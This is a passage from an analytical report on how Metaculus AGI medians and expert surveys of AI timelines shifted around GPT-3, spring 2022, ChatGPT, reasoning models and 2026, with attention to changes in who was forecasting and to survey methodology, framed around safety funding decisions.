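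The quartiles (the dates by which the forecast gives a 25% and a 75% chance) are worth recording because the median alone is not enough to make the correction, and because the quartiles can move by very different amounts. Between late October 2025 and the 2026 reading on Metaculus, the 25% date for general AI came forward by less than seven months, the median by about two and a half years, and the 75% date by more than eight years, from June 2045 to October 2036. Most of the change was in the slow scenarios, which might matter more than the median to a funder who had been supporting work expected to produce results in the 2040s.

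The mean date would not be useful, because forecasters can assign probability to the years after 2199 without saying how much later they expect the event. In one 2025 reading of Metaculus's general AI question, they assigned 1.4% to those years.

### When the forecasters change

A Metaculus community prediction can move when forecasters join or withdraw, even if nobody changes their mind. Metaculus's documentation gives an example. Alex forecasts 80% and Bailey 60%, so the community prediction is 70%. Cedar joins with 20%, and it falls to 60%. Then Bailey withdraws, and it falls to 50%, although Alex and Cedar haven't changed their forecasts.

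In April 2022, shortly after a run of impressive AI papers, the median on one AGI question fell by six years, to 2036. New forecasters may have contributed to the drop. Over the month before, the number of forecasters had risen from 284 to 354, and about 60 of the newcomers had arrived within a few days. Readers who noticed the drop wondered whether the existing forecasters had updated or the new ones had shorter timelines.

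The 70 newcomers were about 20% of the 354 forecasters, but if they all forecast after everyone else's latest update, the formula above gives them 87.5% of the weight.

Now suppose, as an illustration, that the original 284 kept their median of 2042 and gave AGI a 40% chance of arriving by 2036. The combined median is 2036 if the weighted average of the two groups' probabilities for that year is 50%. With *x* as the newcomers' probability:

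0.125 × 40% + 0.875 × *x* = 50%, so *x* ≈ 51%

The newcomers would only have needed a median just before 2036 to produce the whole six-year fall by themselves. If every forecaster had counted equally, the newcomers would have had 20% of the weight:

0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × *x* = 50%, so *x* = 90%

Only a very unusual group of newcomers would give a 90% chance by 2036. The true weight was probably in between, because some of the original forecasters must also have updated that month, which would have put their forecasts back among the newest. Changes in who was forecasting could therefore explain all of the fall or only a little of it, and we can't tell which from the public median.

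Individual forecasts could show whether the median fell because newcomers joined or because the original forecasters changed their minds. A researcher would recompute the median at the end of the month using only the 284 people who had forecast by the beginning. A result of 2042 would mean the newcomers caused the fall, 2036 would mean the original forecasters had changed their minds, and a date in between would show how much each contributed. It would also help to separate the people who forecast again from those who didn't, since someone who left their forecast untouched might have been unmoved by the news or might have forgotten about the question.

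Anyone with access to the data can recompute the community prediction for a chosen subset of users, as a Metaculus employee did on more than a thousand yes/no questions for *wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best*. Without that access, a researcher can at least record the number of forecasters alongside each median and be suspicious when both jump at once.

Even with a fixed group of forecasters, the median can move without anyone changing their forecast, because Metaculus lets users renew an old forecast unaltered. Metaculus encourages this in *Now You Can Reaffirm Your Predictions* as a way to make the community prediction more accurate. A renewed forecast counts as the most recent, so it gains weight. If a group of sceptics all renewed their forecasts in the same week, the median date would move later. A researcher would need individual data that includes these renewals to tell them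 from real updates.

### Contradictory answers, strange tests and unpaid forecasters

Forecasts on related questions don't always fit together. In the 2026 reading, the median for weak AGI was September 2027, and on another question the median gap between weak AGI and the first superintelligent AI was 28.1 months. Adding the two puts the first superintelligent AI in January 2030, ten months before the median for general AI. That order is odd, because the general AI question only requires a system that can do things like answer exam questions and build a model car. Medians don't add up exactly, and only 357 people had answered the question about the gap, so this isn't a strict contradiction, but the forecasters clearly don't share one picture of the future.

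Forecasts on different Metaculus questions can be inconsistent with each other and still be useful for studying milestones. If forecasts on one question are always a few years too early relative to another, the error drops out when a researcher compares each question with its own past. For this purpose, that is a better defence of the forecasters than the usual one, which is that they are volunteers with thousands of questions to keep up to date and can't be expected to check every pair for consistency.

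The criteria are a bigger problem because their relation to AGI can change over time. Traders on Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* gave a 76% chance that the system that resolves the general AI question won't deserve to be called AGI, though very few people had traded. The weak AGI question may instead be too strict. A company might never train its best model to play *Montezuma's Revenge*, and companies rarely publish how many SAT exams were in their training data. Chatbots also refuse some requests in ways that would reveal they are machines in a Turing test.

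When the Manifold market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* opened, the Metaculus median was 18 October 2025. That date passed with the Metaculus question still open. One Manifold trader bet no because of the Atari game and the requirement for a unified system. If forecasters gradually conclude that nobody will run the tests, the median will move later, and someone using it to measure AI progress would mistake that shift for a slowdown.

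Metaculus is reluctant to rewrite open questions, because changing their meaning would be unfair to people who have already forecast. This keeps the series comparable over time, but its tests for AGI look stranger every year. Forecasters can also ignore the detailed criteria and answer with their own idea of AGI. That would be bad forecasting, but it might bring the series closer to what a safety funder means by AGI.

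Metaculus forecasters earn only scores, so they have little reward for updating a forecast on a question that might stay open for years. Their record on AI questions that have resolved is modest. *metaculus predictions are much better than low information* compares the community prediction with a simple base rate using the Brier score, which is the average squared error of a probability forecast. Lower is better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. On AI questions, the community scored 0.210 and the base rate 0.248. Across all questions, the community did far better, scoring 0.127 against the base rate's 0.247.

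Selecting the best forecasters doesn't obviously help. In the Metaculus employee's analysis, groups of the 5 to 30 people with the best records almost always did worse on average than the whole crowd.

Low accuracy matters less here than it would to someone planning around the forecast, because mistaken beliefs about AGI can influence funding just as correct ones can. But unpaid forecasters tend to update when a subject is in the news, so their forecasts may follow media coverage more closely than paid forecasts would. That makes it harder to find cases where forecasts and headlines disagree, which are the informative ones.

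A series with a consistent bias can still show when expectations changed. If the crowd is always five years too early, or always misreads the same clause, the median will still jump in the right week. Changes in who is forecasting are a more serious problem because they happen just when a milestone arrives and attracts new people, but even they distort the size of the jump more than its timing. The newcomers of April 2022 probably came because of that spring's papers, so the drop in the median is decent evidence that those papers changed what some people expected, or at least drew in people who already expected AGI soon. It is poor evidence that the typical forecaster moved by six years, so it can't reliably supply the estimate of that shift used in the mediation equations.

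## How Metaculus moved around GPT-3, ChatGPT and reasoning models

The largest shift toward earlier Metaculus AGI dates came in 2022, mostly before ChatGPT. The weak AGI date also moved much earlier around the time of GPT-3, but most of that shift had reversed by October 2021. After reasoning models appeared, the general AI date moved later by about three years during 2025, then most of that shift reversed in the first half of 2026.

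### The readings

Metaculus charts each question's full history, and a researcher running the test should download the data behind the chart, as a forum user did in 2023. The medians below come from pages and articles that recorded them at the time.

The early readings are second-hand. *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* (2022), a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, covers August 2020 to April 2022. It almost certainly concerns the weak AGI question, because the level before the drop matches the figure for weak AGI in a July 2023 news report, The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, and is 15 years away from the figure for general AI. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) gives both medians as of 31 October 2022, the day a forecasting tournament closed. The next readings come from Leong's *Metaculus Predicts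 Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (2023), written ten days after GPT-4's release, and from The Decoder's report.

From about the start of 2025, most readings come from Metaculus itself. The rest come from Ånestrand's *Forecasting AGI* (2025), the 80,000 Hours podcast transcript *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*, and a saved copy of the general AI page in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*.

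| Date of reading | Weak AGI median | General AI median | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | about 2050 | not yet open | The Decoder |
| August 2020 | 2032 | – | *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* |
| November 2020 | 2032 | – | same thread |
| October 2021 | 2047 | – | same thread |
| Probably early 2022 | October 2042 | mid-2057 | The Decoder |
| 12 April 2022 | 2036 | – | *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* |
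| 31 October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 | Hadshar |
| 24 March 2023 | about mid-2025 | about 2033 | Leong |
| July 2023 | January 2026 | October 2031 | The Decoder |
| Around the start of 2025 | 11 December 2026 | July 2031 | Metaculus (weak), 80,000 Hours (general) |
| 4 February 2025 | – | mid-2030 | Ånestrand |
| By 22 February 2025 | – | 4 April 2030 | Metaculus |
| By mid-July 2025 | 2 May 2027 | – | Metaculus |
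| By end of August 2025 | 19 April 2027 | – | Metaculus |
| Late October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 | Metaculus |
| January 2026 | – | November 2033 | 80,000 Hours |
| 15 March 2026 | – | September 2032 | Longterm Wiki |
| Mid-2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 | Metaculus |

The last reading is from after 15 May 2026, because the same page shows the result of a question about Italian gas storage on that day. It is probably from before October, because its 25% date for weak AGI, 23 September 2026, would otherwise have already passed.

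### GPT-3

In early 2020, Metaculus's median forecast for weak AGI was about 2050. By August, about two months after OpenAI opened access to GPT-3, it had fallen 18 years to 2032. Some of that fall may have come before GPT-3, since the first reading is from early in the year. The median was still 2032 in November but had risen to 2047 by October 2021. The lower forecast may therefore have lasted for most of a year, but 15 of the 18 years had been reversed within 16 months of GPT-3's release.

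The small number of forecasters probably explains much of the size of the move. According to The Decoder, only about 20 people had forecast at the beginning. With that few, the Metaculus formula gives the five newest forecasts 54% of the weight, so a handful of enthusiasts who joined after reading about GPT-3 could have outweighed everyone else. By March 2022 the question had 284 forecasters. If the later arrivals were less excited than the first ones, the median would have drifted back even if nobody changed their mind.

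Overreaction would have produced the same curve, but in that case the same people would have moved their dates earlier in 2020 and later in 2021. Checking this would require individual forecasts.

A third possibility, which Greg Colbourn raised in the forum thread, is that forecasters had been waiting for GPT-4 and gave up when OpenAI didn't announce it. But time passing without weak AGI can't by itself explain a 15-year shift. For example, if the August 2020 forecast gave weak AGI a 5% chance of arriving by October 2021, its failure to arrive should have moved the median to the date by which the old forecast gave a 52.5% chance. If each year around the median carried 2.5% of the probability, that date would be one year after the old median.

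Forecasters would have needed bad news to move the rest of the way, and there wasn't much of it. The general AI median also drifted later through 2021. When users of the forum LessWrong discussed this under *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*, one recalled 2021 as a year of research that supported the case for scaling up models. A change in who was forecasting fits the rebound better than disappointment does. The parallel drift in the general AI question isn't independent evidence for either explanation, because many of the same people answer both questions.

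GPT-3 is therefore a poor case for the funding test, because a funder who took the weak AGI median seriously would have felt more urgency in the second half of 2020 but much less a year later. The relevant grants are those decided in that window.

### Spring 2022

By 12 April 2022 the weak AGI median had fallen six years, to 2036. DeepMind had published Chinchilla two weeks earlier, and PaLM and DALL·E 2 had appeared in the first week of April. By 31 October the median had fallen another eight years, to 2028. Gato may have contributed to this second drop but not to the first, because DeepMind didn't publish it until May.

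So the first part of the response took about two weeks, and the full 14-year shift took no more than seven months. The shift also lasted, as the weak AGI date is between 2025 and 2027 in every later reading in the table. New forecasters may account for some of the April drop, but those who joined in a single month are unlikely to have kept the median down for four years.

The Decoder's figures conflict with this account. Its article gave the weak AGI median as October 2042 "about a year ago", which would be summer 2022. That would require the median to have risen from 2036 back to 2042 after April and then fallen 14 years in about three months. The Decoder more likely misread the chart, since 2042 was the median just before the April drop. The article's year-old figure for general AI, mid-2057, probably comes from the same part of the chart, so the table places both figures in early 2022.

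Other forecasters were much less impressed by AI progress in 2022. In the tournament Hadshar describes, people with strong records on shorter-range questions gave a median date of 2060 for a system harder to build than Metaculus' weak AGI but easier than its general AI.

### When did the break come?

The LessWrong users disagreed about when the general AI series turned. One of them had downloaded the data and made two straight-line extrapolations, neither of which proved accurate. The first used all the data and showed the predicted date coming 5.5 years earlier with every year that passed, so that it would meet the current date on 9 October 2025. The second used only the data from 2022 onwards, which showed the predicted date coming 16 years earlier per year and put AGI on 31 October 2023.

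Another user saw an inverted V in the chart, with dates drifting later through 2021 and then falling "like a stone". The peak seemed to be in December 2021, which puzzled the user because nothing obvious explained a turn that month. Chinchilla, PaLM, Gato and DALL·E 2 would have been an obvious explanation for a break in or after February 2022.

Others doubted the chart could support such a precise date. Some forecasts made in early 2022 predicted later dates than some made in late 2021, so the noise was large enough to hide the exact month. One person suggested chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its intermediate steps, since it was attracting attention around then. Another thought the chart showed a single steep update in early 2022 and was fairly flat afterward. Someone also warned that the type of curve one fits can determine the answer in advance.

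That warning is sound, because a sloping line fitted to a sudden drop must start falling before the drop happens. An inverted V can therefore put its peak months too early. The line could easily start falling in December even if forecasters didn't change their minds until April.

The weak AGI median fell from 2047 in October 2021 to about 2042 before the April drop, so something other than Chinchilla or PaLM moved forecasters over the winter. But it fell another 14 years over the following seven months. The single-update view is also wrong, because the general AI median fell by about seven years between October 2022 and March 2023.

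The spring 2022 part of the decline is more useful for studying funding, because the forecasts moved a long way while AI was getting little mainstream coverage.

### ChatGPT and GPT-4

In the last readings before ChatGPT, from 31 October 2022, the median forecast was 2028 for weak AGI and 2040 for general AI. On 24 March 2023, ten days after GPT-4's release, Leong reported forecasts of a little over two years for weak AGI and about ten years for general AI. By July, the forecast dates were January 2026 for weak AGI and October 2031 for general AI.

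The lag was therefore under five months, but these readings can't show how far under, or how much of the change came from ChatGPT and how much from GPT-4. Between March and July the weak AGI date moved later by perhaps half a year, so a little of the spring excitement wore off, while the general AI date kept moving earlier. The overall shift to earlier dates lasted more than a year on both questions. Around the start of 2025, the median was December 2026 for weak AGI and 2030 or 2031 for general AI.

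How much of the total shift came before ChatGPT depends on how one measures it. The simplest way is to count the years the date moved. Before ChatGPT, the weak AGI date moved by about 14 years and the general AI date by 17. After ChatGPT, they moved by 2.5 years and nearly 9 years, respectively. These calculations start from The Decoder's figures for early 2022 and take 2028 and 2040 to mean the middle of those years.

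But a date only five or six years away can't move nine years closer, so it is fairer to compare the fraction of the remaining time that each shift removed. If the weak AGI median had stayed at October 2042, 20 years would have been left on 31 October 2022. Instead, 5.7 years were left, a cut of 72%. If the median had then stayed in mid-2028, 5.0 years would have been left in July 2023. Instead, 2.5 years were left, a cut of 50%.

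| | Weak AGI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Years earlier, early 2022 to October 2022 | 14.3 | 17.0 |
| Years earlier, October 2022 to July 2023 | 2.5 | 8.7 |
| Share of the shift before ChatGPT, in years | 85% | 66% |
| Cut in remaining time before ChatGPT | 72% | 49% |
| Cut in remaining time after ChatGPT | 50% | 51% |

On the general AI question, the forecast time left halved before ChatGPT and halved again within nine months of its release. Most of the drop in calendar years came before ChatGPT, but the two periods matter about equally when measured by the share of remaining working time a safety project would lose. In the weak AGI series, the earlier period had the larger drop on both measures.

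This makes it harder to tell from ChatGPT's release whether forecasts or headlines drive safety funding. Forecasts moved a good deal after the release, so either could explain a rise in funding in 2023. Only money that arrived between April and November 2022 would be clear evidence for forecasts.

Many forecasters may also have had no good evidence of AI progress until a public release. In the LessWrong discussion, one user objected to the idea that people should have updated years earlier, when GPT-3 already existed. They wrote that AI news had sounded from the outside like the promotion of cryptocurrency scams, and that people could tell the difference only by using the models. For people in that position, forecasts that followed publicity would not be irrational.

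The weak AGI question also gained forecasters over this period, from 354 in April 2022 to 747 in July 2023, so more than half of the later group was new. As with the April drop, it's impossible to tell from the public median how much of the fall came from these newcomers.

### Reasoning models

The table has no readings between July 2023 and the end of 2024, so it can't show the effect of o1-preview alone. Over those 18 months, the general AI median moved from October 2031 to somewhere between April 2030 and July 2031. Even if o1-preview and o3 caused all of that change, they brought the median forward by at most a year and a half.

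The sources give different dates for early 2025. 80,000 Hours put the general AI median at July 2031 at the start of the year. Ånestrand put it in mid-2030 on 4 February, and a copy of Metaculus' page saved no later than 22 February showed 4 April 2030. All three could be right if the median moved about a year earlier during January and February, which would be a natural response to o3 and R1. 80,000 Hours may also have read the chart imprecisely. Either way, there is no sign that the date moved later in the weeks after those releases.

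Metaculus' median forecast then moved later, to June 2033 by late October 2025 and November 2033 by January 2026. The total shift is two years and four months from 80,000 Hours' starting point, or three years and seven months from Metaculus' own. The time remaining until the median date grew from 5.1 years in February 2025 to 7.8 years in January 2026.

Part of this shift came from the passage of time. In February 2025 forecasters gave a 25% chance that general AI would arrive by October 2026. If 10% of their total probability was on dates before late October 2025, the passing of those dates without general AI should have moved the median to the old 55% mark, which was no later than about November 2031. The actual median was a year and a half later than that, so forecasters had also become more pessimistic about how soon general AI would arrive. The 75% date moved even further, from April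 2038 to June 2045.

The weak AGI question, by contrast, gives no clear reason to think that forecasters became more pessimistic. Its median moved from December 2026 to October 2027, but the earlier forecast had also given a 25% chance of weak AGI by 10 September 2025. Once that date passed without weak AGI, the median should have moved, with no other news, to the date by which the earlier forecast gave a 62.5% chance. That date was probably in late 2027 or early 2028, roughly matching the new median. Most of the change came between August and late October, when the 25% date passed, but this was also shortly after OpenAI released GPT-5, which disappointed the public.

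The forecast on Anthony's question about human-machine parity before 2040 fell from 97.5% in 2024 to 96% in late November 2025. Because both figures are near the top of the scale, the drop is weak evidence of pessimism.

### Why the general AI date moved later

80,000 Hours gives the fullest explanation, though it is about people in the AI industry more than Metaculus forecasters. OpenAI had trained its reasoning models with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check, mainly in mathematics and programming. Many people hoped the skill would carry over to messier work, as earlier training to follow instructions had. During 2025 it became clear that this wasn't happening much, and models that were excellent at mathematics still couldn't reliably book a flight.

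Computing power might also limit further progress. 80,000 Hours attributed more than two-thirds of the improvement to letting models think for longer. Going from almost no thinking time to a minute was feasible, but going from one minute to a hundred would have needed more chips than the world had. Reinforcement learning also looked inefficient, because a model might reason for hundreds of pages and learn only whether its final answer was right. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated that it could be a millionth as efficient as the older kind of training.

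The podcast's host, Rob Wiblin, said he was not very confident in this explanation, and AI companies had found something new to scale up each time an older method stopped producing gains. But the explanation fits the Metaculus data. Only the general AI question includes a robotics test, and the gap between the two questions' medians grew from a little over three years in early 2025 to more than five and a half years by October. One would expect the gap to grow if forecasters had lost confidence in progress on the skills that reasoning models had failed to improve.

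The wording of the question may also have limited how much progress in reasoning models affected the forecast. One system has to pass every test, so the date depends on the test that takes longest to pass. In February 2025, Ånestrand judged that robotics and a set of programming problems were furthest from completion, and that programming was improving very fast. If robotics is the last test to be passed, better mathematics does little to bring the date forward. This could explain why the median moved only slightly earlier after o3, but not why it later moved back.

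Metaculus users can also nominate "key factors" for a question and vote on them, but these don't help much. In the copy that Longterm Wiki saved in March 2026, the factor with the most votes was a war between China and Taiwan, marked as making general AI arrive earlier.

New forecasters could again have contributed, since the number of forecasters on the general AI question rose from 1,499 in February 2025 to about 1,800 in October.

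The median also does not reliably move earlier when a company releases a new model. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, found that the general AI date moved later around 13 of 30 major releases.

In 2025, o3 and R1 received heavy coverage, but the median date for general AI was later at the end of the year than at the start. Donors who respond to headlines therefore had reason to give more that year, while those who followed the general AI date had reason to feel less urgency. Donors who followed the weak AGI date had no such reason.

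### The reversal of 2026

The pessimism lasted less than a year. The median date for general AI moved from November 2033 in January 2026 to September 2032 in mid-March, and then to November 2030 by the middle of the year. This shift of three years in roughly four to six months brought the date back to within about seven months of Metaculus's February 2025 median. The new date was eight months earlier than 80,000 Hours' figure for the start of 2025.

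In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin traces the change in mood to Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model that programmers began to trust with substantial projects in December 2025. If that was the cause, the Metaculus median lagged by at least a month. Programmers were already astonished in December, but the median date was still at its latest in January. The lag is unsurprising on a question with about 1,800 forecasters, most of whom leave their forecasts unchanged for long periods.

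More evidence followed in early February, when Anthropic and OpenAI released stronger coding models on the same day. Wiblin also withdrew part of the earlier argument about cost. Redwood Research had found that AI was completing increasingly long programming tasks for a steady 3% or so of what a human would charge, so longer thinking wasn't making the models uneconomical.

Other forecasters also moved their dates. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months, and that Eli Lifland's moved by a similar amount. The update defines this milestone as the point when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Wiblin's AGI forecast came forward by about a year. The Metaculus median moved two or three times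 as far, which suggests that it overshot in 2025, in 2026, or in both years.

In hindsight, the 2025 shift toward later dates looks like the bigger mistake. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that most, including those of AI experts, had been too slow. This result covers only near-term forecasts and doesn't show that general AI will arrive in 2030. But someone who relaxed in late 2025 because of the Metaculus median would have been reacting to a change that had largely disappeared by the following summer.

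The mid-2026 medians, September 2027 for weak AGI and November 2030 for general AI, are the most recent in the table, and both have probably moved since. The 25% date for weak AGI passed in September 2026, which by itself would have led a consistent crowd to move that median into 2028 by now. But other news favors earlier dates. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reported in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now thought AI would probably surpass the best human AI researchers during 2027. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected this soonest, had given it a 50% chance of happening before 2029. If Metaculus forecasters reacted in the same direction, the general AI median has moved earlier again, while the weak AGI median could have moved either way.

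## What expert surveys and forum timelines add

On Metaculus, most of the shift toward earlier AGI dates came before ChatGPT's release. Other groups may have changed their forecasts at other times, and funders may have followed those groups more closely. Surveys of AI researchers, forecaster panels and timelines posted on forums help to show when other groups' forecasts changed, although few of these sources have more than three data points.

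### How far apart readings can be

Two readings of a forecast can show that it changed at some point between them. To credit the change to a milestone, a researcher needs one reading before the milestone, one after it, and no other milestone between the two readings. If a survey runs every *T* days, on dates unrelated to AI releases, the chance that it falls between two milestones *g* days apart is *g*/*T*, or 100% when *g* is longer than *T*.

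| Milestones | Days apart | Chance that an annual survey separates them |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 and Chinchilla | about 650 | 100% |
| Gato and ChatGPT | 202 | 55% |
| ChatGPT and GPT-4 | 104 | 28% |
| GPT-4 and o1-preview | 548 | 100% |
| o1-preview and o3 | 99 | 27% |
| o3 and R1 | 31 | 8% |

An annual survey can therefore distinguish most of the four episodes, though in 2022 this depends on lucky timing. It works poorly for separating milestones within an episode.

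Readings taken far apart in time also miss changes that reverse. The weak AGI median on Metaculus fell by 18 years around the time of GPT-3, then rose by 15. Someone who saw only the first and last readings would have found a shift of three years and concluded that GPT-3 hardly mattered.

### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts emails people who recently published at leading AI conferences and asks when HLMI will be feasible. Half give the number of years until the chance reaches 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half give the chance that HLMI will be feasible within 10, 20 and 40 years. AI Impacts fits a curve to each person's three answers and averages the curves. The headline date is when the average curve reaches 50%. A smaller group gets the question about all occupations instead.

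| | 2016 | June to August 2022 | October 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Publication venues | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| All tasks (HLMI), 10% date | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| All tasks (HLMI), 50% date | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| All occupations, 10% date | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| All occupations, 50% date | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

The 2022 survey happened to be well timed. AI Impacts collected the answers between 12 June and 3 August, after that spring's model releases and before ChatGPT came out.

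The researchers' 50% date for HLMI had barely moved by the 2022 survey, despite GPT-3, Chinchilla, PaLM and Gato. The one-year change, from 2061 to 2060, may be an artifact of the calculation, since AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) originally gave 2059. The date for the occupations question moved later by 26 years. Then, in the 14 months between the end of the 2022 survey and the start of the next, the HLMI date moved earlier by 13 years and the occupations date by 48.

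"Barely moved" slightly understates the change before 2022. People who learn nothing new tend to keep giving the same number of years until a milestone, so their predicted dates drift later. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, an essay comparing several kinds of AI forecast, Alexander looked at 32 narrower tasks that appeared in both the 2016 and 2022 surveys. The typical predicted date moved three years later over those six years. At that rate, the HLMI date would have drifted to 2064, so an answer of 2060 might reflect about four years' worth of good news about AI. That is still much less than the 14 years by which Metaculus's weak AGI median moved in 2022 alone.

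The AI researchers and the Metaculus forecasters apparently changed their expectations at different times. In the AI Impacts data, unlike on Metaculus, forecasts and headlines moved together between August 2022 and October 2023, so either could explain a rise in funding over that period.

Professional researchers reacted later than volunteers on a website, perhaps because many of them work on narrow problems and don't follow the rest of the field. Alexander points out that the 2022 respondents didn't expect AI to play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker until 2027, although a program had beaten top professionals in 2019. They also expected AI to need four to ten years to do five tasks that ChatGPT could do a few months later. Such researchers might only revise their view of AI as a whole when a model becomes so famous that everyone tries it. If so, the survey partly measures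 how headlines affect scientists.

### Did the researchers change their minds?

The 13-year shift compares two different samples, so it could reflect a change in who answered rather than a change in opinion. By Alexander's count, only 45 of the roughly 740 respondents in 2022 (about 6%) had also answered in 2016. To compare the same people over time, AI Impacts contacted everyone who had completed the 2016 survey or a similar one from 2019, but it did this in 2022, too early to help explain the 13-year shift.

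The most obvious change in the sample is the increase from two publication venues to six. To check its effect, Grace and colleagues compared 2023 respondents who had published at one of the two original conferences with those who hadn't. The two groups' 50% dates for HLMI differed by only three months. Their dates for occupations differed by about six years, still far less than the 48-year shift between surveys.

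Where respondents studied matters more. Those who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else. But the median of a combined group always lies between the medians of its parts, so even if AI Impacts had switched from surveying nobody educated in Asia to surveying only people educated there, the date would have moved by at most 11 years. A more realistic change of ten percentage points in their share would move it by about one year. Citation counts and years in the field had no significant effect on the forecasts.

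People who choose to answer could also differ from those who don't. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that expert surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about AI. AI Impacts tried to prevent this by describing the subject vaguely in its invitations and, in 2023, by paying respondents $50. Only 7.6% of respondents in 2023 said they had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive. A bias that stays the same from one survey to the next doesn't affect the change between them, and the response rate was similar in both years (17% and 15%).

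Chance is also an unlikely explanation. Grace and colleagues compared the two samples with Yuen's test, which discards the most extreme answers before comparing averages and is useful because some people answer "never". Among respondents who gave years rather than probabilities, the expected wait fell by 12.5 years for HLMI (confidence interval 7.6 to 17.4) and by 37.5 years for occupations (13 to 62).

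The wording of the question greatly affects the date, but it can't account for the change between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. In 2023, people who gave years put HLMI 17 years away and people who gave probabilities put it 34 years away, but even 34 years is less than the 37 that the whole 2022 sample gave. The wait also fell by about 35% for both the tasks and occupations questions, from 37 years to 24 for tasks and from 142 to 93 for occupations. A researcher who wants one number from these surveys should probably use that percentage, since the number of years depends so much on the wording.

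It is less clear what the researchers changed their minds about. For the 32 specific tasks in both surveys, the predicted dates came forward by an average of only one year, and 11 of them moved later. Their forecast for when truck driving would be automated didn't change, but the expected wait for full automation of their own job, AI researcher, fell by about 22 years. Many of them seem to have become more impressed with AI in general without expecting much faster progress on the next few steps.

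AI Impacts ran a fourth survey in 2024, which could show what researchers forecast after GPT-4 but before some of the reasoning models. *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (AlexChalk, 2025) asked for recent surveys, and Grace replied that the 2024 results should be out soon. AI Impacts was still promising them in October 2025, and its blog listed no results in May 2026. Until they are published, the surveys provide no evidence about reasoning models.

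### The persuasion tournament

Asking the same people twice would remove the composition effect. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament came close to doing this before and after ChatGPT's release. The Forecasting Research Institute paid 80 superforecasters (people with excellent records on short-range questions) and 89 experts to forecast, argue and revise their answers over four months, ending on 31 October 2022. It then sent them a follow-up survey between November 2022 and February 2023, and most of that period was after the release.

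Unfortunately, only one question related to timelines appeared both times. It asked for the chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, which the follow-up treated as a sign of transformative AI. Hadshar gives these medians for people who took the follow-up:

| Group | Tournament | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.75% (34 people) | 3% (78 people) |
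| All experts | 16.9% (10 people) | 10% (58 people) |
| AI experts only | 25% (5 people) | 5% (23 people) |

Superforecasters' forecasts barely changed after ChatGPT. Experts' forecasts fell, but this may be another composition effect rather than growing scepticism about AI. At most 10 of the 58 experts in the follow-up had answered the question during the tournament, and those who chose to answer it then were probably the ones who took explosive growth most seriously. The institute could check by comparing only the people who answered twice.

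The superforecasters are a better group to compare, with 34 people in the earlier reading, but their answers weren't consistent enough to detect a small change. In the follow-up, they gave a 3.8% chance of such growth by 2070 but only 3% by 2100, although the chance can't fall with a later deadline. That discrepancy is larger than the supposed effect of ChatGPT. Some people also answered in November, before ChatGPT existed, and the follow-up offered no reward for accuracy. The comparison suggests that ChatGPT didn't transform the superforecasters' view of the long-run economy, but it can't show how ChatGPT affected their AGI dates.

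### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's newer panel allows a much better comparison, although it started too late to cover any of the milestones from GPT-3 to R1. It asked panellists in summer 2025 how important AI would be by 2040, and asked again between 20 April and 11 May 2026. 264 experts and superforecasters answered both times.

On the scale used, level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. The average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters. It barely moved in a comparison group from the general public, from 7.18 to 7.25. Most people stayed close to their earlier answer, but about 15% rose by more than one level and 11% fell by more than one, and these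 changes partly cancel out in the average.

These are real changes of mind, because the same people answered both times. But nobody can convert a fifth of a level into years, and the impact of AI in 2040 depends on how people use it as well as when AGI arrives. The two readings are also about nine months apart, so the panel would have missed a reversal like the one on Metaculus, where the general AI date moved later and then came back over much the same period.

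In 2026, the panel forecast when AGI would arrive. The median year was 2047 among superforecasters and 2050 among experts. The institute reported no earlier answers, so for now these are a baseline for later surveys.

The AGI question is also worded unusually, since panellists have to predict what most of the panel will agree on. Similar wording had already caused an argument over a question about three scenarios for AI in 2030 (slow, moderate and rapid progress), in which the institute asked what percentage of panellists would choose each one at the end of that year. *Introducing LEAP*, the post that launched the panel, reported the average answer for rapid progress as a 23% chance that it would happen.

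Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected that a share of votes isn't a probability. Someone who is 51% sure that 30% of the panel will choose the slow scenario should answer 30%, and so should someone who is 99% sure. The share of votes a panellist expects a scenario to get can also be far from the probability they give it. Suppose a panellist gives rapid progress a 10% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to choose that scenario if it happens and 20% to choose it if it doesn't. The expected share is 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 20% = 27%, almost three times the panellist's own probability.

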